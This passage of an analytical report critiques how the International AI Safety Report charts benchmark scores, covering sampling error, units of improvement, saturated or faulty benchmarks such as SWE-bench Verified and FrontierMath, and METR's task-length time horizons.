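| AIME, both papers of one year | 30 | 80% | 7.3 points | 66% to 94% |

The formula treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones. This makes sense for a claim such as "the model can answer graduate-level science questions". If the claim is only about these 198 questions, the only uncertainty comes from variation between runs. Runs vary because, as Bengio and colleagues note, models produce inconsistent outputs even for identical inputs. An evaluator can reduce the effect of this variation by averaging several runs, but that does not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of questions when the claim is about the larger pool.

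Small differences between systems often fall within these margins. In the March 2026 ranking in *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 leads the American models on SWE-bench Verified with 80.8%, and MiniMax M2.5 leads the Chinese ones with 80.2%. The difference is three tasks out of 500, and each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The survey reasonably calls the scores near-identical, and they don't show which model is better.

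Two models that take the same test can be compared more precisely if the evaluator publishes their results question by question. Suppose model A answers 168 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions correctly and model B answers 158. Treated as separate samples, their scores differ by 5 percentage points with a standard error of 3.8, which is weak evidence that A is better. Now suppose the detailed results show that A alone was right on 16 questions and B alone on 6, and that they agreed on all the others. Only the 22 disagreements matter for the comparison, and the standard error of the difference falls to

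√(22 − 10²/198) / 198 ≈ 2.3 points.

The same 5-point gap is now more than twice its standard error. A percentage on a chart gives no access to this information.

Frontier lines also tend to overstate capability, because the highest score is often partly luck. If ten equally capable models each had a true success rate of 80% on questions like those in GPQA Diamond, each score would have a standard error of 2.8 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the ten scores would on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high, and the frontier line would show roughly 84%. The effect is smaller for real models because they take the same test and tend to fail on the same hard questions. But a lucky record stays on the line until a later model beats it, and testing more models produces more lucky records.

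Error bars on the chart would help with all of this, but they would not show the total uncertainty. The sampling error for a score of 85% on GPQA Diamond is 2.5 points. The effects of wording, contamination and scaffold can be several times larger, and the sampling error formula doesn't include them. The October 2025 update cites a finding that reasoning models' performance can drop by as much as 65% when researchers rephrase the benchmark questions.

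### Points, errors or odds

The next choice is the unit in which to measure improvement, which can affect which benchmark appears to have improved more. The article by Bengio and colleagues reports that between about December 2024 and October 2025, the leading score rose from about 75% to 85% on GPQA Diamond and from about 10% to 25% on FrontierMath.

Scores rose by 15 percentage points on FrontierMath and 10 on GPQA Diamond, but GPQA Diamond had the larger proportional drop in errors. Its share of wrong answers fell from 25% to 15%, a reduction of two-fifths, while FrontierMath's fell from 90% to 75%, a reduction of one-sixth.

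A third unit is the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The gains are

GPQA Diamond: ln(0.85/0.15) − ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.73 − 1.10 ≈ 0.64

FrontierMath: ln(0.25/0.75) − ln(0.10/0.90) = −1.10 + 2.20 = 1.10

The first difference is 0.64 before rounding. The odds of a correct answer nearly doubled on GPQA Diamond and tripled on FrontierMath.

| Unit | GPQA Diamond | FrontierMath | Larger gain |
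|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 15 | FrontierMath |
| Share of errors removed | 40% | 17% | GPQA Diamond |
| Log-odds | 0.64 | 1.10 | FrontierMath |

Correcting GPQA Diamond for guessing changes the numbers a little but not the order. The share of questions answered correctly without guessing rises from 67% to 80%, a gain of 13 points or 0.69 in log-odds. The share of errors removed remains exactly 40%, because the correction multiplies the errors at both dates by the same factor.

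Sampling error makes all three comparisons less certain than they appear in the table. If the FrontierMath scores refer to the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, and we treat the results at the two dates as separate samples, the difference between the two benchmarks' improvements is about 1.0 standard errors in points, 1.5 in errors removed and 1.3 in log-odds. The true uncertainty is probably lower, since both dates use the same questions. Still, these four scores are not enough to show which benchmark improved more in any of the units. The individual improvements are more certain, at 2.5 standard errors for GPQA Diamond and about 5 for FrontierMath.

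Log-odds have a theoretical advantage. Suppose a model has ability θ, a task has difficulty *d*, and the chance of success is

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − *d*))).

The log-odds then equal θ − *d*, so when θ rises by one unit, they rise by one unit on easy and hard tasks alike. The gain in percentage points, however, depends on the starting score. If ability rises by one unit a year and a benchmark's tasks are all equally difficult, a score that starts at 5% will rise over the next six years to about 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The yearly gain grows from 7 points to 23 and then shrinks back to 7, although ability improves at a constant rate. A line that flattens near the top of a chart, as a line for MATH is likely to do, is therefore weak evidence that progress has slowed.

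The theory depends on assumptions that real benchmarks only roughly satisfy. Tasks vary in difficulty, and faulty answer keys can keep even a perfect solver below 100%. Log-odds are also sensitive to small changes in scores near 0%. Bengio puts the best SWE-bench Verified score at "almost 0%" at the beginning of 2024. If that means two of the 500 tasks were solved, the log-odds are −5.5, and if it means ten were, they are −3.9. Those eight tasks change the log-odds by 1.6, which is more than the whole FrontierMath gain in 2025.

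In a report for policymakers, the axis should show percentages, which are widely understood, and run from 0% to 100%. If it started at 70%, a score of 85% would appear three times as high as a score of 75%, though it is only 13% higher. The text can then add a second unit that suits the question. Errors removed is a good unit for someone who has to check or repair an AI system's mistakes, because it relates directly to their workload. Log-odds are better for comparing the speed of progress on an easy test and a hard one.

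### Compute budgets and the s1 experiment

Figure 1.5 of the 2026 report shows how the accuracy of a single model, s1, on AIME 24 (the 30 AIME problems of 2024) and GPQA Diamond changes when the model uses more computing power to answer. Muennighoff and colleagues built s1 by training an open model with 32 billion parameters on just 1,000 questions with worked-out reasoning. It is a small model and is not one of the leading systems in Figure 1.4.

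The researchers then controlled how long s1 reasoned about each question. To shorten the reasoning, they cut it off and made the model answer. To lengthen it, they prevented the model from finishing and added the word "Wait" to its text. The model then continued and sometimes corrected an earlier mistake. Because the model stayed the same, the rise in accuracy comes from the additional compute, which makes this a cleaner experiment than comparing o1 with GPT-4o.

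The evidence for the upper end of the AIME curve is weaker than the evidence for the overall rise. Muennighoff and colleagues raised s1's score from 50% to 57%, or from 15 to 17 correct answers out of 30, by making the model continue past the point where it would normally have stopped. Even if the longer reasoning solved two new problems and the model still solved all 15 earlier ones, the gain is only about 1.5 standard errors. GPQA Diamond, with 198 questions, is the more reliable of the two tests.

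The curve doesn't show how much a leading system would gain from the same increase in compute. A stronger model might already solve most problems with short reasoning and gain little, or it might make better use of the extra steps. The curve also can't be extended indefinitely. The October 2025 update cites a study in which reasoning models failed on problems above a certain complexity even when they had enough computing power. The reference has an asterisk, and researchers disagree about how to interpret such failures, but the study is a good reason not to assume that more compute will eventually solve every problem.

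The s1 result affects the interpretation of Figure 1.4. According to Bengio, the best models now typically combine reinforcement learning after their initial training with more compute when they answer. The line from 2023 to 2025 therefore connects models that answered immediately to models that reasoned at length, and its rise reflects both better models and more compute per answer.

The logarithmic relation given earlier, score ≈ *a* + *b* · log₁₀(*C*), could be used to separate the effect of a better model from that of a larger compute budget. Suppose an old model scores 40% with one unit of compute per question and a new model scores 60% with ten units. If tests of the new model at several budgets show that *b* is 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, the new model would score about 48% with one unit. The better model then accounts for 8 of the 20 points, and the larger budget accounts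 for 12. Without testing the new model at a second budget, nobody could calculate this split, and a reader would probably credit the model with all 20 points.

Both parts of the rise are real in the sense that users can get the higher score, but a better model raises the score at the same cost, whereas the larger budget has to be paid for again with every question. Bengio and colleagues add that a system's effective capabilities can improve after its initial development as people give it more compute, so even an accurate score for a finished model can become too low. For each point on a chart, the data file should give at least the amount of text the model could generate per question, the number of attempts and the scaffold, and preferably the cost.

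## Flagging saturated and faulty benchmarks

Even a carefully documented score can mislead if the benchmark leaves little room for improvement or marks correct answers wrong. A chart whose axis runs to 100% doesn't show either problem.

### Saturation and the attainable maximum

A benchmark's *attainable maximum* is the highest score a perfect solver could get. It is below 100% when some answer keys or tests are wrong, because a perfect solver gets no credit for answering those questions correctly. A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score so close to the attainable maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them.

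Suppose 10 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, or about 5%, had a wrong answer key. The highest attainable score would then be 188 out of 198, or 95%. A system that scored 85%, with 168 correct answers, would appear to have 15 points left to gain but could gain only 10. A system that scored 92%, with 182 correct answers, would appear to have 8 points left but could gain only 3. The ten errors would therefore account for a third of the apparent room for improvement at 85% and more than half at 92%.

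If a share *e* of the keys is wrong and a system gets no credit on those questions, the share of sound questions it solves is

*s* / (1 − *e*),

where *s* is its score. A score of 85% with 5% wrong keys therefore corresponds to about 89% of the sound questions.

Other faults affect scores differently. If a four-option question has no correct option, a perfect solver has to guess and will match the key a quarter of the time, so 5% of such questions would lower the expected maximum by only 3.75 points. In a coding benchmark, tests that are too lenient accept wrong solutions, which inflates scores but leaves the maximum at 100%. Calculating the maximum therefore requires knowing the kinds of error as well as the error rate.

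A system can also score above the attainable maximum. To be marked right on 192 questions in the GPQA example, it would have to match at least four wrong keys. It might match them by luck, by making the same mistake as the question's author, or by having seen the key in training. None of these shows better scientific ability, so a score above a well-established maximum is a reason to investigate.

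One workable test for saturation is to compare the remaining room for improvement with the sampling error. For two models that score about 92% on GPQA Diamond, the difference has a standard error of 2.7 points if we treat the results as separate samples. A clear lead would have to exceed 5 points, but only 3 are available. The benchmark would be saturated for ranking those models, although a question-by-question comparison might still detect a smaller lead.

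This calculation does not use the human baseline. After a system passes the experts' score of 70% on GPQA Diamond, the benchmark can still separate it from better systems.

Once a benchmark is saturated, a top score gives only a lower bound on ability. If an old model and a new one both reach the maximum on a test of dangerous knowledge, the test can't show how much more the new one knows. This matters for safety because, as Bengio and colleagues note, companies and governments rely partly on benchmarks and similar evaluations to make decisions about releasing models.

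Saturation also complicates comparisons between companies and countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes evaluations as "outpaced by the progress they were built to measure" and reports a shrinking gap between the top models. The models may have become more similar in ability, but scores would also converge if models of different ability all scored near the maximum on the same tests. A harder test would help distinguish these explanations.

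### Where the editions put their warnings

All three publications since January 2025 have cautions about benchmarks, but none of them appears in the caption of the chart it affects.

| Edition | Captions of the benchmark charts | Key messages | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | No warning of saturation, contamination or wrong answers | Capabilities are hard to measure and define | Some models trained on benchmark solutions; results often fail to replicate on new data |
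| October 2025 | No such warning | Benchmark results and real-world effectiveness differ | Contamination can inflate scores; overlap on SWE-bench Verified; "known shortcomings" of evaluations |
| February 2026 | No such warning | Many common evaluations are outdated, contaminated or narrow | Most developers do not track or disclose contamination; multiple-choice tests allow shortcuts; definition of "saturated" |

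The 2026 edition has the most prominent warning. In the key information for the section on current capabilities, Bengio and colleagues write that many common capability evaluations are outdated, affected by data contamination or focused on a narrow set of tasks, and so "provide limited insight into real-world AI performance". The caption of Figure 1.4, two pages later, doesn't indicate which of the four benchmarks, if any, they consider outdated.

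Bengio and colleagues define saturation in section 3.2, on risk management, about 80 pages after the chart. A benchmark is saturated when many models' scores approach the top score and it no longer strongly distinguishes between them. They give no example, and the word doesn't appear in the capability chapter, where readers would need the concept to interpret the MATH line. In section 3.1, they warn that models can find correct answers to multiple-choice questions through shortcuts, which inflates their scores, but they don't mention GPQA Diamond, the multiple-choice test in the chart.

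The October 2025 update uses neither "saturated" nor "outdated". It discusses contamination twice in the body, once for evaluations in general and once for coding. The January 2025 edition uses "outdated" to describe the evidence on capabilities, which ages as new models come out, not the tests. Section 1.3.2 of that edition mentions that some models had trained on benchmark solutions and scored well without being able to do the task in real-world contexts.

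Three captions in the January 2025 edition include other kinds of cautions, so lack of space doesn't explain why warnings about benchmarks are missing. A short warning in the caption would also reach people who copy the figure into a presentation without the surrounding text.

### SWE-bench Verified: memorised problems and faulty tests

Contamination inflates scores on SWE-bench Verified, while tests that reject correct solutions lower them.

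The October 2025 update cites verbatim overlap of up to 35% as evidence of contamination, against 18% on comparable tasks. The comparison is useful because some overlap is normal in code, where many programs contain the same standard lines. But 35% is the highest overlap found, and a typical model may have had less. The reference is also marked with an asterisk, which indicates industry affiliation. The update reports the finding in the text after Figure 2, the chart of SWE-bench Verified scores, while the 2026 edition's section on current capabilities includes only the general warning.

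A simple calculation shows how contamination could affect a trend. Suppose a system can solve half of all unfamiliar problems and has memorised the solutions to 20% of the benchmark. Its expected score is

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 60%.

If the next model is no better at unfamiliar problems but has memorised 40% of the benchmark, its expected score is 70%, and the line on the chart rises by 10 points with no improvement in ability. This can easily happen with SWE-bench Verified because its problems come from public projects, and the maintainers' fixes are public too.

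Testing the same models on new problems of the same type and difficulty would measure the effect of contamination. The update comes close to such a test by citing results from LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark whose designers tried to minimise contamination. Bengio reports that, without external tools, the top reasoning model solved 53% of its medium-difficulty tasks and none of the hard ones. However, these tasks differ from those in SWE-bench Verified, so the gap between the scores is not an estimate of contamination.

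On 23 February 2026, 20 days after the 2026 edition came out, OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified. The technology news site The Decoder covered it in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

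The audit shows that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems (16.4%) are faulty, which is 59.4% of the 138 audited. Applying the 59.4% rate to all 500 would give 297 faulty problems, but the audit does not support that estimate because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed. Faulty tests are likely to be more common among those than among problems that models regularly solve.

If a perfect solver failed all 82 and passed the rest, the attainable maximum would be 418 out of 500, or about 84%. This is a rough estimate. The problems OpenAI did not audit may include more faulty tests, which would lower the maximum. A test that rejects some correct solutions may also accept others, which would raise it. In the calendar example, a perfect solver might happen to choose the date the test accepts.

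With a maximum of 84%, the benchmark left much less room for improvement than it seemed to. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 80.8% in its March 2026 ranking, or 404 problems solved. That leaves 96 unsolved, but on this estimate only 14 of them are within reach. Those 14 are worth less than 3 points, which is smaller than the gap of about 5 points needed to rank two models clearly. A system that scores well above 84% may have guessed what the faulty tests require or may remember it from training, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

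OpenAI has an interest in the audit's findings because it competes on this benchmark, and an Anthropic model led the American models in the March ranking. But outsiders can check the audit's claims because the problems and tests are public. Epoch AI also rated the benchmark "Flawed" on 3 September 2026, on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, but that page describes OpenAI's audit, so the rating may not be independent confirmation.

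Bengio and colleagues could have included the overlap finding, which had appeared in their own series four months earlier, but the audit didn't yet exist.

### FrontierMath: a correction and a forecast

FrontierMath had better protection against contamination because nearly all of its problems are unpublished. According to Bengio and colleagues, more than 60 mathematicians had also vetted them. Yet the corrected version that Epoch AI issued in June 2026, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of all the problems.

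The two facts are probably connected. Keeping problems secret stops developers from training on them, but also stops outsiders from finding mistakes. Outsiders can check SWE-bench Verified because its problems are public, but developers can also train on them. A benchmark could reduce both risks by giving a few independent auditors confidential access, though this would add some risk of leaks.

Because 42% of the problems were corrected, the highest attainable score on the original version was somewhere between 58% and 100%. It was 58% only if every correction changed the answer and a perfect solver would always have missed the old one. Some errors may have been in the wording, with no effect on the answer. The score of about 25% in the 2026 edition was therefore between 25% and 43% of the highest attainable score.

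The correction also means that scores from before and after it are not directly comparable. Tier 4, the research-level part of the benchmark, had 50 problems at its launch in July 2025 and has 43 in the corrected version. If a model had solved 20 of the original 50, or 40%, and the seven removed problems were all ones it had failed, its score would rise to 47% without any new solution. A chart should show such a change as a gap in the line, with older models retested on the new version where possible.

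Bengio and colleagues quote a forecast for this benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions. The experts saw a 50% chance that AI models would reach 55% accuracy on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027, and 75% by 2030.

It is natural to compare the 55% with the score of about 25% reported in the same edition and conclude that models had 30 points to go. But the 25% seems to be for the benchmark as a whole. In their technical supplement, Bengio and colleagues divide the problems into roughly a quarter at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, half that require graduate-level knowledge, and a quarter at research level. A model that solved 60% of the easiest group, 18% of the middle one and 4% of the hardest would score

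0.25 × 60% + 0.5 × 18% + 0.25 × 4% = 25%.

If "undergraduate-level" refers to the easiest group, such a model would have passed the 2027 mark before the forecast appeared in the report. But none of the supplement's groups has that name, and Epoch AI describes Tiers 1 to 3 as a range that starts with undergraduate problems. The forecast could refer to the easiest tier or to all three.

In the newest result, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version of Tier 4, the hardest tier, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). When the tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. GPT-6 Astra later solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

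A Tier 4 score can't strictly settle a forecast about easier problems, but it would be very surprising if a system that solves nearly all the research-level problems failed a quarter of the undergraduate ones. Models have almost certainly passed both marks, the later one more than three years early. However, if the forecast refers to the original version and many of its answer keys were wrong, it may have been impossible for any solver to score 75%.

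The size of this miss is informative, because the experts thought it as likely as not that models would still score below 75% on undergraduate-level problems at the end of the decade. But a single case doesn't show that their forecasts are poor in general, since events given a 50% chance should happen half the time.

### Humanity's Last Exam: errors in two subjects

The errors in Humanity's Last Exam seem to be concentrated in chemistry and biology, although this may only reflect where people have looked. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the benchmark's answers in these subjects are likely wrong. The October 2025 update cites this analysis, but only as one of three references for saying that evaluation practices have "known shortcomings". A reader would have to look up the reference to learn that it concerns the benchmark in Figure 1.

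The caption of Figure 1 has no warning. The sample question printed beside the scores is from chemistry and is there to show readers what an expert-level question looks like. FutureHouse estimates that nearly one in three chemistry answers is likely wrong, though nothing suggests that this particular question is faulty.

If chemistry and biology make up a share *w* of the questions and the other subjects have no errors, the highest attainable total score is 1 − 0.3*w*, or 94% for a share of one-fifth. At that share, the errors hardly matter for the best score in August 2025, 26%, which could rise by 68 points instead of 74. They would matter a great deal for a system at 90%, and they already matter for anyone who wants separate scores for chemistry and biology, where the maximum would be about 70%.

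The figure is an estimate of likely errors, and experts can disagree about difficult questions. But even half that error rate would justify a sentence in the caption.

### How much room was left

The table covers the five benchmarks that the two latest capability publications chart over time. Room is the distance to the attainable maximum where the audits allow an estimate of that maximum, and to 100% otherwise. Entries marked "or more" or "at most" are bounds, which hold because the best score to date can't fall.

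| Benchmark | Last score in the series | Later score | Known errors | Room at the earlier score | Room at the later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (full test set) | 94.8%, September 2024 | 94.8% or more | No rate reported | 5 points | At most 5 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 85%, October 2025 | 85% or more | No rate reported | 15 points | At most 15 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | Over 60%, mid-2025 | 80.8%, March 2026 | At least 82 of 500 problems | Under 24 points | About 3 points |
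| FrontierMath | About 25%, October 2025 | 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, September 2026 | Corrections to 42% of problems | 33 to 75 points | About 2 points on Tier 4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 26%, August 2025 | 26% or more | About 30% of chemistry and biology answers | At most 74 points | At most 74 points |

The scores in a row may come from different evaluators, so the table is unsuitable for calculating rates of progress. A missing error rate also doesn't mean that a benchmark has few errors. Nobody would have known FrontierMath's error rate before Epoch AI corrected the benchmark.

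FrontierMath appeared to have more room for improvement than any other benchmark in the 2026 chart, but its hardest tier was saturated seven months after publication. Because even a benchmark with plenty of room can saturate between yearly editions, the writers need to consider how fast scores are rising as well as how high they are.

### The case for keeping MATH

MATH was nearly saturated when the International AI Safety Report selected it, but it shows the jump made by reasoning systems such as o1. A harder benchmark might not have shown that jump as well. For example, FrontierMath scores were below 2% at its release in 2024, so its line would have been almost flat while MATH scores were climbing.

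Keeping a saturated benchmark on a chart also shows how much systems have improved. According to Bengio, systems scored around 5% on MATH at its release in 2021, and o1 scored 94.8% three years later. Removing the MATH line would hide one of the largest documented gains in the field, and could look like an attempt to choose only tests on which AI still does badly.

The problem is the part of the line after the jump. o1 came out in September 2024, 14 months before the end of the 31-month chart. If the line showed the full test set, it could have risen by only about 5 more points after that. A reader who sees it level off might conclude that progress in mathematics had slowed, but models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad during the same period. The line probably shows only the hardest level of MATH, which would have left more room at first, but it would still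 have flattened soon afterwards.

A curve that flattens near the maximum score can also overstate models' ability, because it suggests that they have mastered the subject. In January 2025, Bengio cited a study in which a preview version of o1 lost 17.5% of its accuracy on simple primary-school word problems when researchers inserted irrelevant sentences. A near-perfect score on standard problems can hide this weakness, and further gains on the same benchmark wouldn't show whether it had been fixed.

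The defence justifies showing the jump in MATH scores but not the flat stretch after it. The report could end the MATH line at the first model within a few points of the maximum and label it "near maximum; no longer tracked". The chart would then keep its best illustration of reasoning systems without showing a false plateau. A later edition could move the shortened line to a separate historical chart and replace it with a test that leaves more room for scores to rise.

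### When to flag, replace or retire a series

A recurring report can make these decisions with a fixed procedure, which also guards against the suspicion that its writers drop benchmarks whose results they dislike. The numerical limits below are judgement calls, and it is most important to set them before the new scores arrive.

1. Estimate the attainable maximum. This takes a random sample of problems, because auditing only those that models fail finds errors efficiently but exaggerates their rate. If experts check 100 random problems and find five that a perfect solver would fail, the maximum is about 95%, with a 95% interval from roughly 91% to 99%.

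2. Compare the best score with that maximum. If the room left is less than twice the standard error of the difference between two models, label the benchmark "saturated" on the chart and end its line there. If the recent rate of improvement would use up the room before the next edition, label it "near maximum" and start collecting results for a successor. GPQA Diamond deserved at least this second label in February 2026, since it had gained 10 points in less than a year and had at most 15 left.

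3. Look for contamination by testing the leading models on new or reworded problems of equal difficulty. If scores drop by more than sampling error can explain, give the size of the drop in the caption. If nobody has run such a test, the caption can state that the problems are public and the effect on scores is unknown. SWE-bench Verified should have had that sentence in both the October 2025 and February 2026 charts.

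4. Treat a corrected version as a new series. Retest the older models on it, or leave a gap between the lines. FrontierMath needs this from June 2026.

5. Replace a saturated benchmark with one that measures the same skill, and show both for at least one edition so that readers can see how the old scale relates to the new one. Humanity's Last Exam had no such overlap when it left the charts after October 2025.

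6. Retire a series immediately, without waiting for saturation, if its faults are as large as the changes it is supposed to show. On SWE-bench Verified, the known faulty tests affect 16 points of the scale, and the rise that Bengio reported for 2025 was about 20. The old chart can stay available with a label, but the next edition shouldn't extend the line.

7. Keep checking after publication. When someone finds a serious fault, add a dated note to the online version of the chart and to its data file. OpenAI's audit would have led to a note on Figure 1.4 in February 2026, and Epoch AI's correction to another in June.

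## Charting task length instead of scores

A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Unlike a percentage score, it has no maximum and can grow from seconds to hours to weeks, so one chart can track progress from GPT-2 in 2019 to today's agents. Bengio and colleagues plot time horizons at the 80% rate in Figure 1.7 of the 2026 report.

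The measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed it because benchmarks were saturating too quickly to compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research tasks of eight hours each. The researchers wrote another 66 tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, because early models failed at nearly everything longer. Identifying which of four files is a shell script, one of the shortest tasks, takes a person three seconds. Writing a program that converts data between two formats, with the rules shown only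 by example, takes 56 minutes. Scoring is automatic for every task.

The researchers then timed people doing the tasks. On the longer tasks, these were professionals with about five years' experience on average, working in the same computing environment as the AI agents. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If three people finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the length is (30 × 60 × 120)^(1/3) = 60 minutes, whereas the ordinary average would be 70. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.

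Each AI agent attempted each task about eight times. On tasks with graded scores, an attempt counts as a success if it reaches a level that represents human performance.

For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to these successes and failures. If *t* is the length of a task, the chance of success is

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*))) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

This is the earlier formula for ability and difficulty, with ln *h* as the agent's ability, ln *t* as the task's difficulty and an added slope β. Fitting the formula to the data gives *h* and β. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. A larger β means that success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. Each task in a family of *n* similar tasks has a weight of 1/√*n*, so that large families don't dominate the fit. A family of 16, for example, counts as four tasks.

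The last step is to plot the horizons on a logarithmic axis against the models' release dates and fit a straight line,

log₂ *h* = *a* + *d*/*D*,

where *d* is the date and *D* is the *doubling time*, the time in which the horizon doubles. For models from 2019 to 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for the 50% horizon, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They trust this slope more than any single model's horizon. If the one-hour tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope hardly changes.

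### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person needs for a task, not the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks new results. In a January note for METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors lists confusing these two times as a misreading and adds that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

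An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would therefore help with only about a third of the tasks.

The choice of threshold has a large effect on the length. Solving the logistic formula for the length at which an agent succeeds with probability *q* gives

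*t*(*q*) = *h* · ((1 − *q*)/*q*)^(1/β),

so the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

In their section on current capabilities, Bengio and colleagues write that the most capable systems reach 50% success on tasks of just over two hours and 80% on tasks of 25 minutes. They do not name a system, but the figures match those for GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives these as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. The ratio of 5.5 between the two task lengths implies a β of about 0.81.

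The curve through these two points predicts 39% success on four-hour tasks and 26% on eight-hour tasks, with success dropping below 25% at nearly nine hours. Even if "just over two hours" meant two and a half, the four-hour prediction would rise only to 41%.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) re-examines METR's results using a different curve, which gives different predictions. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, its success rate is 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *t* is the task's length and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon would then succeed on 25% of four-hour tasks. For GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes, the half-life curve gives 30% at four hours, but it also puts the 80% horizon at 44 minutes, well above the 25 that METR measured. METR's curve does not imply that agents with a horizon of two hours or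 more fail at over three-quarters of four-hour tasks, so that claim would need its own evidence.

Neither threshold is close to the reliability that many jobs require. Extending GPT-5's logistic curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Bengio and colleagues caution that 80% probably falls short of what many professional settings need, although their summary describes 80% success as completing tasks "reliably".

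### Why the editions imply different doubling times

Publications in the series give several growth rates for what looks like the same quantity. When a source gives only two horizons, *h*₁ and *h*₂, a time *T* apart, the doubling time is *T*/log₂(*h*₂/*h*₁). For the October 2025 update, this is 12/log₂(120/18) ≈ 4.4 months.

| Publication | Threshold | Growth reported | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
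| October 2025 update | 50% | 18 minutes to over 2 hours in a year | Under 4.4 months |
| Article accompanying the update | 50% | About 40 minutes to over 2 hours, January to August 2025 | About 4.4 months or less |
| 2026 report, summary | 80% | Under 10 minutes to about half an hour in a year | Under about 7.6 months |
| 2026 report, Figure 1.7 | 80% | Trend over about six years | About 7 months |

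The 80% horizon appears to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon. When Kwa and colleagues fitted both thresholds over the same period, the doubling times were 204 days for 80% and 207 days for 50%, a difference well within the margin of error. According to tdo's figures, GPT-5 also raised the best horizon by about a quarter at both thresholds, from 110 to 137 minutes at 50% and from 20 to 25 minutes at 80%.

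The period accounts for nearly all of the difference between the chart's rate and the update's. Using only 2024 models, still at the 50% threshold, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days. The update's 4.4 months is about 133 days. Changing the threshold moves the chart's doubling time from 204 to 207 days, shortening the period then lowers it to 143, and using two endpoints instead of a fitted line lowers it to about 133. The exact contribution of each step is uncertain because few models came out in 2024, but the small effect of the threshold is well supported.

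Endpoints can still distort a rate. The 18 minutes in the update by Bengio matches the value Kwa and colleagues give for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024. If the comparison runs from that model to GPT-5 in August 2025, almost 14 months later, the doubling time is about 4.6 months. The comparison in the article by Bengio and colleagues starts at about 40 minutes, which matches OpenAI's o1. The two starting points give nearly the same rate, which is somewhat reassuring, but both comparisons end at "over two hours", and METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 ran from 68 to 281 minutes. If the start is fixed at 18 minutes and the period at one year, those limits give doubling times of 6.3 and 3.0 months.

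The 2026 report's summary is consistent with the seven-month doubling trend but doesn't confirm it, because the starting horizon of "under 10 minutes" is only an upper limit. Dividing o1's 50% horizon of 39 minutes by four to six gives an 80% horizon of about 6.5 to 10 minutes. Growth from there to half an hour in a year implies a doubling time of 5.5 to 7.4 months.

The caption of Figure 1.7 is misleading about the doubling rate. Bengio and colleagues write there that task length has doubled about every seven months "in recent years", but this is the rate over the past six years, as they correctly state in the main text. The rate in the most recent years was faster. In the main text, they also compare today's 30-minute tasks with tasks of "a few seconds" in 2019, which seems to mix success thresholds. GPT-2's two-second horizon is for 50% success, so its 80% horizon would be less than one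 second.

The half-hour figure also seems to come from a newer model than the 25-minute figure elsewhere in the report. METR added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to its tracker on 19 November 2025, just before the report's data cut-off, with a 50% horizon of 173 minutes. Dividing that by GPT-5's ratio of 5.5 gives about 32 minutes. If the half-hour figure does come from this model, the statement that the most capable systems reach 50% on tasks of "just over two hours" was already out of date, since the best value was close to three hours.

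### METR's revisions in early 2026

On 29 January 2026, five days before the 2026 report came out, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of its estimates. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total to 228. Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, and others were easy to pass by exploiting a loophole. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, an open-source evaluation system from the UK AI Security Institute, but this affected the results much less than the task changes did.

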